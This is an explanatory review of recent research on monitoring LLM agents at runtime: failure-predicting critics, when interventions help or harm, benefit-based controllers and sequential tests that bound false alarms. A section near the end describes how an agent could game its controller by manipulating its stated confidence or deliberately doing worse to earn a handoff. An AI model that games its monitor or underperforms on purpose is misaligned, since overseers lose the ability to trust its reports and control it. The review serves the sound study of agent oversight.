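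Calibration did not reliably fix the problem. Vasudev and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant chosen to make the probabilities match observed failure rates. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so with a fixed threshold it only changes how often alarms occur. For GLM-4.7 the constant was 8.81, so a raw score had to exceed about 97% to count as 60% after calibration, and interventions fell by 71%. For MiniMax-M2.1 the constant was 1.05 and interventions fell by only 3%, even though this was the agent that most needed fewer interruptions. Results were mixed even for GLM-4.7, where calibration raised success on GAIA but slightly lowered it on HotPotQA.

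Vasudev and colleagues also tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 on HotPotQA with Qwen-3-8B, but even the best, 0.7, gave 54% success, compared with 57% without the critic. At 0.6, the critic gave 51%, and interrupting the agent equally often but at random gave 49%, a difference too small to be conclusive on so few tasks. If the timing of the interruptions hardly mattered, most of the harm must have come from interrupting the agent at all.

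Many of the interruptions came too early. In every case where an intervention turned a success into a failure, the undisturbed agent had solved the task in its first two steps. For example, Qwen-3-8B had the right answer at the start when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened and the agent began to search, which set off another alarm, and the agent used up its 18 steps without submitting an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

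Vasudev and colleagues suggest blocking interventions during the first two steps, which recovered two to three points. But a similar rule would have removed the benefit on ALFWorld. When they allowed only late interventions there, Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% without intervention.

Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. A critic that correctly spots an error may therefore interrupt an agent that is about to fix it.

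Telling an agent to reconsider is risky when its work is correct. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), asking another model, Qwen3-14B, to replan when it had accurate information lowered its success on ALFWorld by 14.9 points. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents finished a task correctly and then received a message that falsely blamed their work for a problem. The 14 models damaged the correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest rate, and it is a later relative of MiniMax-M2.1, the model the critic harmed most. The accusations were more forceful than the critic's warning and the agents couldn't disprove them, so the critic wouldn't necessarily cause damage at the same rates. But the results make it more plausible that MiniMax-M2.1's collapse reflects how the model responds to criticism.

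A more detailed warning can still make an agent worse. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the stock warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote about the task and the flagged action. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without the critic. MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. It may work better to tell agents to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. When Mao and colleagues gave two models this instruction, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%.

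### The most a perfect critic could achieve

To find out how much a better critic could help, Vasudev and colleagues calculated the gain if the system intervened only on runs that were going to fail. With no disruptions, the second term of the formula disappears and the gain is p × r. On HotPotQA this came to 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. These maximum gains are small because interventions rescued few of the failing runs.

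They compared this with running the agent twice from the start, without interruptions, and always picking the better run, which would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. Dividing both sets of gains by the agents' failure rates gives the share of failed tasks that each method turns into successes.

| Agent | Failures rescued by intervening | Failures rescued by a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 26% |
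| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 31% |

A failing agent did better with a fresh start than with a rollback in the middle of the task. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise choosing among finished runs when d, the share of otherwise successful runs that intervention ruins, is larger than r, the share of otherwise failing runs that it rescues. In that case, intervening helps only agents that fail more than half the time.

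The advice depends on having a way to recognise the better run. Vasudev and colleagues tested the critic on tasks where one run had succeeded and the other had failed. It chose correctly on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM-4.7 but only 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, and an LLM judge that saw just the answers did about as well as chance. These samples are tiny, but so far the 11-point gain has been shown only for a perfect selector. Picking the highest-scoring run also means that errors in the score can determine the choice. A second run at least doubles the cost, and it is unsuitable for tasks with lasting effects, such as sending emails or moving money.

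The second runs also show a weakness in the break-even formula. If 11% of tasks fail on the first run and succeed on the second, about as many should do the reverse, because both runs have the same expected success rate. Suppose a developer tested an "intervention" that did nothing by comparing two ordinary runs of Qwen-3-8B. The developer would record r = 11/43, or 26%, and d = 11/57, or 19%. The break-even rate would be 43%, the same as the agent's failure rate, so the formula would correctly predict no change. But if the developer applied the same r and d to harder tasks, on which the agent fails 60% of the time, the formula would predict a gain of almost 8 points from doing nothing.

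In the set of 100 tasks described above, Qwen-3-8B's disruption rate was also 19%. Chance could therefore explain most of its disruptions, but it can't explain MiniMax-M2.1's. Vasudev and colleagues report 7.3 disruptions for every recovery for that agent. On HotPotQA, this would mean the interventions rescued about 4 tasks in 100 and spoiled about 30.

Xiao and colleagues reduced this noise by copying the agent's exact state and running the agent from there twice, once with the intervention and once without. They also had the model always choose its most likely next word, so the two runs differed only because of the intervention.

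### Testing the critic on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot before enabling a critic. The developer runs the agent on 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions, under the same conditions, and counts failures, recoveries and disruptions. The developer then enables the critic only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

A 50-task pilot can detect a large loss but not a small gain. If MiniMax-M2.1's 26-point loss on HotPotQA is typical, about 32 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting the 4.5-point gain predicted for ALFWorld would require about 640 tasks. With one run per task, the 95% margin of error on that prediction is about ±11 points, so the pilot could not rule out a loss. The disruption rate is especially uncertain because an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of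 50 tasks. Vasudev and colleagues see the test mainly as a way to find out when not to intervene, which is a reasonable use when the losses are large.

Small pilots can also guide other choices that have large effects. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) used 20 labelled tasks per benchmark to choose between models, and got better results at lower cost than by always using the stronger one. On some benchmarks, their best and worst models differed by more than 50 points.

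Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, propose a more informative experiment. Whenever the system could intervene, such as when the agent proposes a change to a customer's order, the software decides at random whether it does. Comparing the final outcomes shows which kinds of action benefit from an intervention, whereas the 50-task pilot shows only whether the critic helps overall. In a simulated shop, reviewing the agent's actions improved success for several kinds of order handling. In another benchmark, the effect of a review varied with the agent and the skill the task required.

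### How far the results carry over

The values of r and d depend on the agent, the intervention and the set of tasks. Xiao and colleagues' agent failed only 13 of 106 ALFWorld tasks when its information was accurate, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' agents failed at least 85%. Xiao and colleagues' intervention, which had the agent look at its surroundings again, rescued 2 of the 13 failures and spoiled 6 of the 93 successes. That gives a break-even rate of 30%, compared with 82% in the earlier pilot on the same benchmark. Vasudev and colleagues warn against measuring the rates on one kind of task and applying them to another.

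Some of the paper's published rates need particular caution. It reports 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA combined. Those counts would mean the agent clearly improved, but its success rate didn't rise on either benchmark. The counts and the success rates can't describe the same set of runs, so the success rates are a safer guide to the critic's effect.

The interventions were also deliberately simple. A warning that an action "may lead to task failure" doesn't identify the problem. Jin and colleagues gave a small Qwen model its error messages and a few retries on two versions of HotPotQA. When the agent had to search for evidence, this fixed 24.2% of the failures that had produced a visible error and 1.5% of the others. When the evidence was supplied, the figures were 63.5% and 1.8%, though much of that improvement came from correcting the format of answers.

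*Wink* (2026) describes a system that gives coding agents targeted corrections and reports that 90.9% recovered after one correction. That figure is not comparable with r, because an LLM judged recovery from the next 15 steps and some agents would have recovered anyway, as about half did in Duan and colleagues' data. Still, targeted corrections may well rescue more runs than a rollback or a generic warning.

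Raising r in this way would also improve the best result a perfect critic could achieve. But predicting failure would still not be enough to decide when to intervene, because two runs can be equally likely to fail even if intervening can rescue only one of them. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) therefore trains the critic on what happens after an intervention.

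## Choosing interventions by their expected benefit

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang and colleagues compare two states in which an agent has the same 82% risk of failing if it continues. Handing the task to an expert would rescue it in the first state, but the expert would fail too in the second, for example because the agent has done something irreversible or has too few steps left. The agent should therefore hand off in the first state and stop in the second. A critic that outputs only the risk of failure scores both states 0.82, so any rule based on that score must treat them the same.

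### The value of each action

Zhang and colleagues assign each action a utility based on its outcome and the steps and handoffs needed to reach it. In ALFWorld, the simulated household chores from the previous section, a completed task is worth 1, a failed one −1, and stopping 0. A handoff subtracts 0.05, and each further step subtracts 0.01. The table applies these values to the two states. It omits the step penalties and assumes that the expert always succeeds in the first state and always fails in the second.

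| Action | Rescuable state | Lost state |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Hand off | 0.95 | −1.05 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Continuing is worth 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × (−1) = −0.64 in both. The advantage of an intervention in state h is

τ(h) = EU(intervene, h) − EU(continue, h),

where EU is the expected utility. For the handoff, this is 1.59 in the rescuable state and −0.41 in the lost one. The break-even formula in the previous section makes a similar comparison, but it averages over many tasks and ignores costs.

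Regret is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the action the system chose. Stopping in both states gives a regret of 0.95 in the first and 0 in the second. Handing off in both gives a regret of 0 in the first and 1.05 in the second.

If the two states are equally common, a system that can tell them apart earns 0.475 on average. A system that receives only the score earns at most 0 on average, by stopping every time. The difference comes entirely from the choice of score. A more accurate risk estimate can't reduce it, because 82% is already the correct risk in both states.

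Such mixtures were common in the ALFWorld data. Among states with an estimated failure risk above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and stopping was best in 48%. With the simplified values in the table, handing off in every high-risk state is better than stopping in every one only if more than 52.5% are rescuable. A rule that had to treat all these states alike would therefore do best by always stopping, even though it would lose the tasks that could have been rescued.

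### When a risk score is enough

A score g is sufficient for control if some rule d, which receives only the score, always picks one of the best actions. In symbols,

P[d(g(h)) ∈ A*(h)] = 1,

where A*(h) is the set of best actions in state h. When the only choice is between continuing and one intervention, the score has to determine whether τ is positive or negative. Two states with the same score can differ in how much the intervention helps, but it can't help in one and do harm in the other. For a single threshold to work, the states where intervening helps must also all lie on the same side of it.

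A risk score can meet this condition. Suppose an agent answering mathematics questions scores 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and can run a check that always produces the correct answer but deducts 0.1 from the score. Running the check yields 0.9, while continuing without it has an expected score of 1 − 1.5p, where p is the risk of failure. The agent should therefore run the check whenever p exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. It needs only the risk score to decide because the check has the same value in every state.

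Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, connect this kind of threshold to Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when a classifier should decline to answer. They also explain why such a threshold can fail for agents: an agent that opens the wrong file can close it and open another, but one that sends the wrong email can't take it back. Stepping in beforehand is therefore worth much more for the email, even if both mistakes are equally likely.

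The same problem arises when a programme has to decide whom to help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts two rules:

- help people for whom E[Y(0) | X] > t (targeting on risk);
- help people for whom E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t (targeting on benefit).

Y(0) is a person's outcome without help, Y(1) is their outcome with help, X is the information the programme has about them, and t is the threshold.

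*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared such rules using an experiment with more than 53,000 college students in New York, some of whom received reminders to renew their financial aid. Targeting the students least likely to renew on time did very poorly. The best policy prioritized students with a middling chance of renewing.

However, their estimates of how much each student would benefit were noisy. A simple model based on each student's predicted chance of renewing without a reminder did better than a more flexible model of the benefit. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) likewise describes cases in which choosing people by their predicted outcome works at least as well as choosing them by the predicted effect, such as when effects are small and the outcome helps predict them. A developer with little data on interventions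 may therefore do better with a risk score than with an estimate of benefit.

### Why calibration does not repair the trigger

Calibration usually applies an increasing function f to the score. If f is strictly increasing, then

g(h) > t exactly when f(g(h)) > f(t).

Every threshold on the old score thus has an equivalent on the new one that flags the same states, so a developer who chooses the best threshold for each score ends up with the same decisions.

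In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) saw fewer interventions after calibration only because they kept the threshold fixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld with the agent's stated confidence. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, reduced the average gap between predicted and observed success rates from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. For a failure score, Platt scaling also left regret unchanged, at 0.358, while isotonic regression, which fits a staircase instead of a curve, raised regret to 0.462. A staircase can give two different scores the same value, and no threshold can then separate them.

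Calibration is still useful when the developer knows the costs and the intervention is equally valuable everywhere. In the mathematics example, a developer with calibrated probabilities can set the threshold at 1/15 without trial runs.

### Prefix branching

To train a system on the benefit of intervening, a developer has to know what would have happened under each action. An ordinary log records only what followed the action the system took. Zhang and colleagues obtain the missing outcomes by a method they call prefix branching:

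1. Run the agent on a task, record the trajectory and select states at which the system could intervene.
2. Start the environment afresh and repeat the recorded actions up to one of those states. If any result differs from the record, discard the state.
3. Let the agent continue from there to the end, and record the utility.
4. Return to the same state, carry out the intervention and record its utility. Stopping needs no run, because its utility is always 0.
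5. Train a controller, the program that chooses the action, to predict these results from the prefix alone.

Xiao and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also measured an intervention's effect by running an agent from identical states. The method here uses the paired outcomes as training data too.

In ALFWorld, the controller receives 26 numbers that describe the prefix, including the step number, the number of available commands, the last action's type, the task type and the agent's stated confidence. It uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It never receives the result of a branch when it makes a decision, so it needs no simulator once deployed.

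Running each branch only once could mislabel a state by chance, so Zhang and colleagues ran both branches five more times from 72 ALFWorld states. The best action stayed the same in 69 of them, and the other three were mostly near-ties.

Running both branches took about twice as long as letting the agent continue. In a separate test with four possible actions, running only 10% of the additional branches, chosen where the trees disagreed most, preserved 76% of the reduction in regret. Running 25% preserved 92%.

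### Changing only what the model predicts

Zhang and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that a controller trained on branches wins simply because it is a more flexible model, so they changed only what the random forest predicted and kept the 26 inputs, the type of forest and the decision rule the same. The rule used two thresholds to divide the predictions into three ranges and assigned one action to each range. Average regret on ALFWorld was 0.513 when the forest predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the utility of intervening.

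Predicting an intervention's advantage over continuing did somewhat worse than predicting its utility. In two repetitions with different random seeds, regret was 0.144 and 0.157 for the advantage, compared with 0.089 and 0.095 for the utility. The option to stop probably explains this. If the agent is certain to finish a task alone, then without step costs, continuing is worth 1 and a handoff is worth 0.95. If neither the agent nor the expert can finish the task, continuing is worth −1 and a handoff is worth −1.05. The handoff's advantage is −0.05 in both cases, although the agent should continue in the first and stop in the second.

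The handoff's own utility easily distinguishes these two tasks. It can't distinguish a task the agent would finish alone from one that only the expert can finish, because it is 0.95 for both. But an unnecessary handoff lowers utility by only 0.05. Estimating the utilities of continuing and intervening separately avoids both problems and reduced regret further, to 0.069.

### A test on 300 new tasks

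The results so far cover single decisions on recorded runs. Zhang and colleagues also let the trained controllers supervise two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as they worked on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. The controllers made a decision after each step the agent took. After a handoff, GPT-5.4 finished the task in place of the expert.

| Rule | Success | Failure | Stopped | Handed off | Average utility |
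|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Decide by failure risk | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | 48.0% | −0.146 |
| Decide by the value of each action | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 35.0% | 0.020 |
| Stop at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller that decided by the value of each action completed 23 more tasks than the one that decided by failure risk, with 39 fewer handoffs. The difference in success would fall just short of conventional statistical significance if the two sets of runs were independent, but both controllers faced the same tasks, which probably makes the comparison more precise.

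The utilities are less impressive. The best controller averaged 0.020, barely more than the −0.010 from abandoning every task after one step. This is partly because the scoring subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success. For a user who considers an abandoned task as bad as a failed one, the success rate is the better measure.

### The intervention has to work

The offline ALFWorld results depend on an unusually good intervention: the expert, a planner built into the simulator. Most real tasks have nothing like it. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three other benchmarks: ScienceWorld (science experiments simulated in text), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HotPotQA. The table shows the regret of the complete controllers, so its ALFWorld figures differ slightly from those in the matched comparison.

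| Benchmark | Intervention | Using failure risk | Using action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Expert finishes the task | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld | Next three steps of a correct solution | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K | Agent works out its answer again | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotPotQA | Agent works out its answer again | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The gains on the two question-answering benchmarks are small, and the one on HotPotQA could be due to chance. A better controller can't achieve much when the intervention rarely changes the outcome. In a pilot on ALFWorld, the agent tried to repair its own work when prompted, and even the best version succeeded in only one of eight states. Every trained controller then learned to stop. In an earlier version of the paper, the ALFWorld gain was about 0.29 for the small agents but only 0.08 for GPT-5.4.

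A reduction in regret doesn't always mean that the risk score lacked information. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the GSM8K intervention with an imaginary one that always gave the correct answer, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127. This is the mathematics example from above, in which the true failure risk is enough to make perfect decisions, so the larger gain must come from how well each controller estimated the risk and acted on it. The matched ALFWorld comparison is therefore the stronger evidence, because both versions used the same learning method.

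The value of an alarm also depends on what the system does next. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to predict when a coding agent would fail. Stopping the agent and restarting from scratch raised the share of bugs fixed from 66.6% to only 66.8%. Because a failing run may contain useful edits, they designed their own restart method, which raised the share to 71.8%.

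Prefix branching also requires an environment that the developer can restore exactly. A simulated kitchen allows this, but a live website may change between runs, and a developer can't make the same real payment twice to compare the outcomes. Sawarni and colleagues' randomised interventions, described in the previous section, don't require replay.

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) present a system that decides when an agent should ask for help. The goal is to ask as rarely as possible while limiting how often the agent works alone when help would have improved its answer. They prove that the best rule is to ask for help when the probability of such an improvement exceeds a threshold. Their system estimates this probability and also asks for help at random in a small share of the cases below the threshold, because it could not otherwise measure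 how often help would have improved the answer in those cases.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of task with three models, and compared it with letting each model decide for itself when to ask for help. At the same rate of missed opportunities, one version of the system asked less often in all 12 combinations of task and model. However, their measure counts help that turns a correct answer into a wrong one the same as help that changes nothing. A developer would therefore need to add a separate penalty for these disruptions before using the rule with an intervention like the critic's warnings.

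### Could an agent game the benefit score?

*Calibration Is Not Control* does not test this. Zhang and colleagues trained the controllers on recorded trajectories, then left them unchanged, and did not train any agent to influence their decisions. In the closest test, they trained a controller on one model's trajectories and used it on the other's, and regret changed by less than 0.05 on each of the four benchmarks. The controller can therefore handle an unfamiliar agent, but an agent that adapts to it could be much harder to supervise.

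An agent could easily manipulate some of the controller's inputs, such as its stated confidence. It would have a reason to do so if its training rewarded every completed task, including those an expert finished, because getting a handoff would then be an easy way to earn the reward.

More accurate estimates wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because an agent can raise the true advantage of a handoff by doing worse on its own. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing a task alone. Continuing is worth 0.80 and a handoff to a reliable expert is worth 0.95, so the advantage is 0.15. If the agent wastes steps until its chance falls to 10%, continuing is worth −0.80 and the advantage rises to 1.75. By then the agent does need the expert, so handing off would be the right choice even according to a perfect benefit score.

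The economics paper *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) models a similar problem with people, who change their behaviour to qualify for a better treatment. The benefit measured for people with a given trait therefore depends on the rule for allocating treatments. For agents, this suggests repeating the branching after each round of training and giving less reward for tasks that an expert had to finish.

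Even if no agent manipulates the controller, regressional Goodhart favours actions whose value it has overestimated. Zhang and colleagues counter this in one version of their controller by replacing the estimated chance of success p with

p − β × s,

where s measures how much the trees disagree and β sets the degree of caution. An action with a high but uncertain estimate can then lose to one with a slightly lower, more reliable estimate. This makes poor interventions less likely, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

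## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate

A developer who checks a score once, at the end of a run, can set the threshold so that it flags 5% of successful runs. If the system applies the same threshold after every step, each check is another chance for a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, the share of successful runs flagged at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 50 checks it is 92%.

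Real scores tend to change little from one step to the next, so the false alarm rate is usually inflated less, but the inflation can still be severe. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested methods for detecting changes in a stream of evaluation scores. A standard test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, repeated at every new score, raised an alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

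The developer could divide the 5% among the checks, allowing 0.25% for each of 20 checks. But this requires knowing the maximum number of steps in advance, and such strict checks miss many failures. A sequential test instead accumulates evidence over the whole run, and its false alarm guarantee holds no matter when it stops. In the same comparison, such a test raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

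### Comparing failing and successful histories

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a sequential test for agents. E-valuator takes the scores from any critic or judge. After each step t, it computes the likelihood ratio

M_t = p_fail(s_1, …, s_t) / p_success(s_1, …, s_t),

which is how much more likely the score history so far is in a failing run than in a successful one.

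Suppose a judge labels each step good or bad, and the labels are independent. In failing runs it labels 60% of steps bad, and in successful runs 30%. A bad label then multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a good label multiplies it by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The ratio starts at 1. After the labels bad, bad, good, bad, bad, it is 9.1, and another bad label raises it to 18.3.

In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, who wins some rounds and loses others but neither gains nor loses on average. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich:

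P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and leaves after reaching $10. The game is fair, so the average amount at the end can't exceed $1. If more than 10% of gamblers reached $10, the average would be above $1. An alarm at a ratio of 10 therefore flags at most 10% of successful runs, however long they last. In the example, the alarm goes off at the sixth label.

The likelihood ratio is an e-process, which means that it is never negative and that its average over successful runs is at most 1, no matter when someone decides to stop. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) contrasts e-processes with p-values, which become invalid when the decision to stop depends on the data. Other e-processes also control false alarms, but in failing runs none accumulates evidence of failure faster on average than the likelihood ratio, measured on a logarithmic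 scale.

### A threshold for an estimated ratio

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities in the ratio. E-valuator estimates them by training a simple classifier for each step, which predicts the chance of success from the scores so far. By Bayes' rule,

M_t = (chance of failure / chance of success) × (overall success rate / overall failure rate).

If 60% of all runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the estimated ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6.

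An estimated ratio may average more than 1 in successful runs, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from data. It records the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs that the classifiers were not trained on, then sorts these peaks. A successful run sets off a false alarm when its peak exceeds the threshold, so the threshold must be high enough that at least 90% of successful runs stay within it. Using the peak of the whole run also solves the problem of repeated checks.

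The calibration runs are only a sample, so their false alarm rate may differ from the true rate. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leaves the true rate above α. E-valuator then sets the threshold at the lowest peak that meets both requirements.

The highest threshold this method can choose is the highest peak among the n calibration runs. That threshold is too low only if all n peaks happen to lie below the true 90% mark, which has a probability of at most 0.9^n. In general, the method therefore needs

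(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.1, the developer needs at least 22 runs, which lower the probability to 0.9^22, or 9.8%. With 21 runs, it is 10.9%, above the 10% limit. If the developer has fewer than 22, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

Twenty-two successful runs is a bare minimum. A new successful run exceeds the highest of 22 peaks only one time in 23 on average, so the threshold flags far fewer than the permitted 10% of successful runs and misses failures. With 100 successful runs, the threshold can be low enough for five of the calibration peaks to exceed it. Calibration uses only successful runs, so an agent that succeeds 18% of the time needs about 120 runs to produce 22 of them. E-valuator also needs separate runs to train the classifiers.

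Since α and δ are separate risks, the overall false alarm rate is only guaranteed to be below their sum. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 90% of the overall rate they wanted and δ to the remaining 10%. For an overall rate of 5%, this split requires at least 116 successful runs.

### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotPotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Of the three agents, two called tools and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step. The scores came from an LLM judge or a small trained critic and were not very informative, with an average AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70 on each dataset.

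E-valuator kept the false alarm rate below the chosen limit on all six datasets. It also caught at least as many failures as any other method that stayed within the limit. The table shows the results for HotPotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, used directly | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the 1/α threshold | 84% | 41% |
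| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Judge's score with a threshold from successful runs | 36% | 12% |

A 40% limit on false alarms would be far too high for most purposes. But the table shows that a threshold set from successful runs can control false alarms for any score, and that the likelihood ratio helps catch more failures.

Calibrating the judge's probabilities did not keep false alarms within the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues show why with an extreme example. Suppose a critic gives 9,900 of 10,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance, and both figures are exactly right. About 50 runs succeed in each group. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance therefore stops half of all the successful runs, a false alarm rate of 50%, even though nearly all of the stopped runs would have failed.

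The token savings were modest. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original level. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the correct answers. The other methods did worse than random skipping, since they needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. In the paper's best reported case, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Unlike random skipping, stopping a run also withholds an answer that is probably wrong.

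### LeBet's readable rules

E-valuator needs a critic or judge to supply the scores. LeBet, the system in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead learns rules that a developer can read. It starts from yes-or-no conditions about the run so far, such as whether at least two tool errors occurred in the first 20 steps. An LLM proposed the basic conditions, and a program varied and negated them to produce 5,356. A search then combined conditions into rules. A rule applies when all its conditions hold, and the monitor fires at a step if any rule applies. The final monitor had seven rules built from ten conditions.

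A single firing is weak evidence, because the monitor also fires often in successful runs. From step 50 on, the share of steps on which it had fired never rose above 68% in 31 of the 34 successful training runs. In 59 of the 146 failing ones, it never fell below 88%. LeBet uses the midpoint, 78%, as a reference and in effect bets at every step that the monitor will fire. Each step multiplies the evidence by

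e^(λX) / (1 − p + p × e^λ),

where X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it stays silent, p is the reference of 0.78, and λ is the stake, about 0.328. A firing multiplies the evidence by about 1.065 and a silence by about 0.768. If the monitor fired on exactly 78% of steps, the average multiplier would be 1 and the bet would be fair.

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.01, so LeBet intervenes when the evidence reaches 100. If the monitor fires at every step, this takes 73 steps, since 1.0655^73 is about 103. Each silence cancels roughly four firings, so after 100 steps the evidence reaches 100 only if the monitor has fired on at least 95 of them. The settings allow interventions from step 50, but the evidence can't reach the threshold before step 73.

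### What 22 successful runs can show

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real software bugs, with the small model Ministral 3 8B as the agent. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120.

| | Stopped by LeBet | Allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Successful without LeBet | 3 | 19 |
| Failing without LeBet | 29 | 69 |

LeBet saved 34.46% of the tokens. Output precision, Chen and colleagues' term for the share of finished runs that solved the bug, rose from 18.33% (22 of 120) to 21.59% (19 of 88). It rose even though fewer bugs were solved, because LeBet removed 29 failures and only 3 successes. Tokens per solved bug fell by 24%, compared with about 2% per correct answer for E-valuator on MATH.

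The published false alarm rate of 13.64% is based on 3 of 22 successful runs, and an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%. The test doesn't show conclusively that LeBet can tell successful runs from failing ones, because stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would stop about six successes on average, and three or fewer about 10% of the time. In the training runs, LeBet stopped only one of 34 successes, but the search had chosen the rules to fit those runs.

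The α of 0.01 limits only one part of the false alarm rate, the risk that the evidence reaches 100 by luck while the monitor's underlying firing rate stays within an assumed limit. Chen and colleagues also allowed 10% of successful runs to exceed that limit, so the guaranteed bound on false alarms would be 11% if the limit were known exactly. LeBet has to learn both the limit and the rules, so the bound also includes terms for sampling error and for how much the rules would change with different training data. By the paper's simplified formula, the bound from 34 successful training runs is at least 34% at 90% confidence, even if the rules would not change at all.

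Readable rules let a developer see what they penalise. Chen and colleagues describe a failing run and a successful run, both of which LeBet stopped at step 73, with identical evidence at every step. In the failing run, the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file. In the successful run, the agent had to fix inconsistent file permissions. It changed the default setting at step 19, and a test at step 28 showed consistent permissions, but the monitor kept firing.

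One of the rules responsible applies when the agent has repeated fewer than two actions in its first 50 steps and has made fewer than 32 failed repeats overall. An agent that never repeats itself always meets both conditions, so LeBet would stop it at around step 73 whatever it was doing. For such agents, the learned rule works much like a hand-set step limit. Stopping there may still save tokens if long runs by this model rarely succeed, but the rule doesn't detect any particular mistake.

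### Is one threshold enough?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold in two ways. The first keeps the false alarm rate within a limit on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 successful runs and a limit of 10%, the threshold can flag up to nine of them. The second is stricter and, like E-valuator's method, keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence.

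They tested the monitors on MATH with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the weaker Mistral-7B, and on two datasets of harmful or toxic conversations. Both simple thresholds controlled false alarms. The stricter one caught about as many wrong MATH answers as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold. E-valuator caught the most failures in one conversation dataset, and the simple thresholds caught the most in the other.

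The comparison also confirmed that combining the 1/α threshold with an estimated ratio is risky. On Mistral-7B, this version of E-valuator exceeded its false alarm limit when the limit was set to 5% and 10%, the settings a cautious developer would be most likely to choose.

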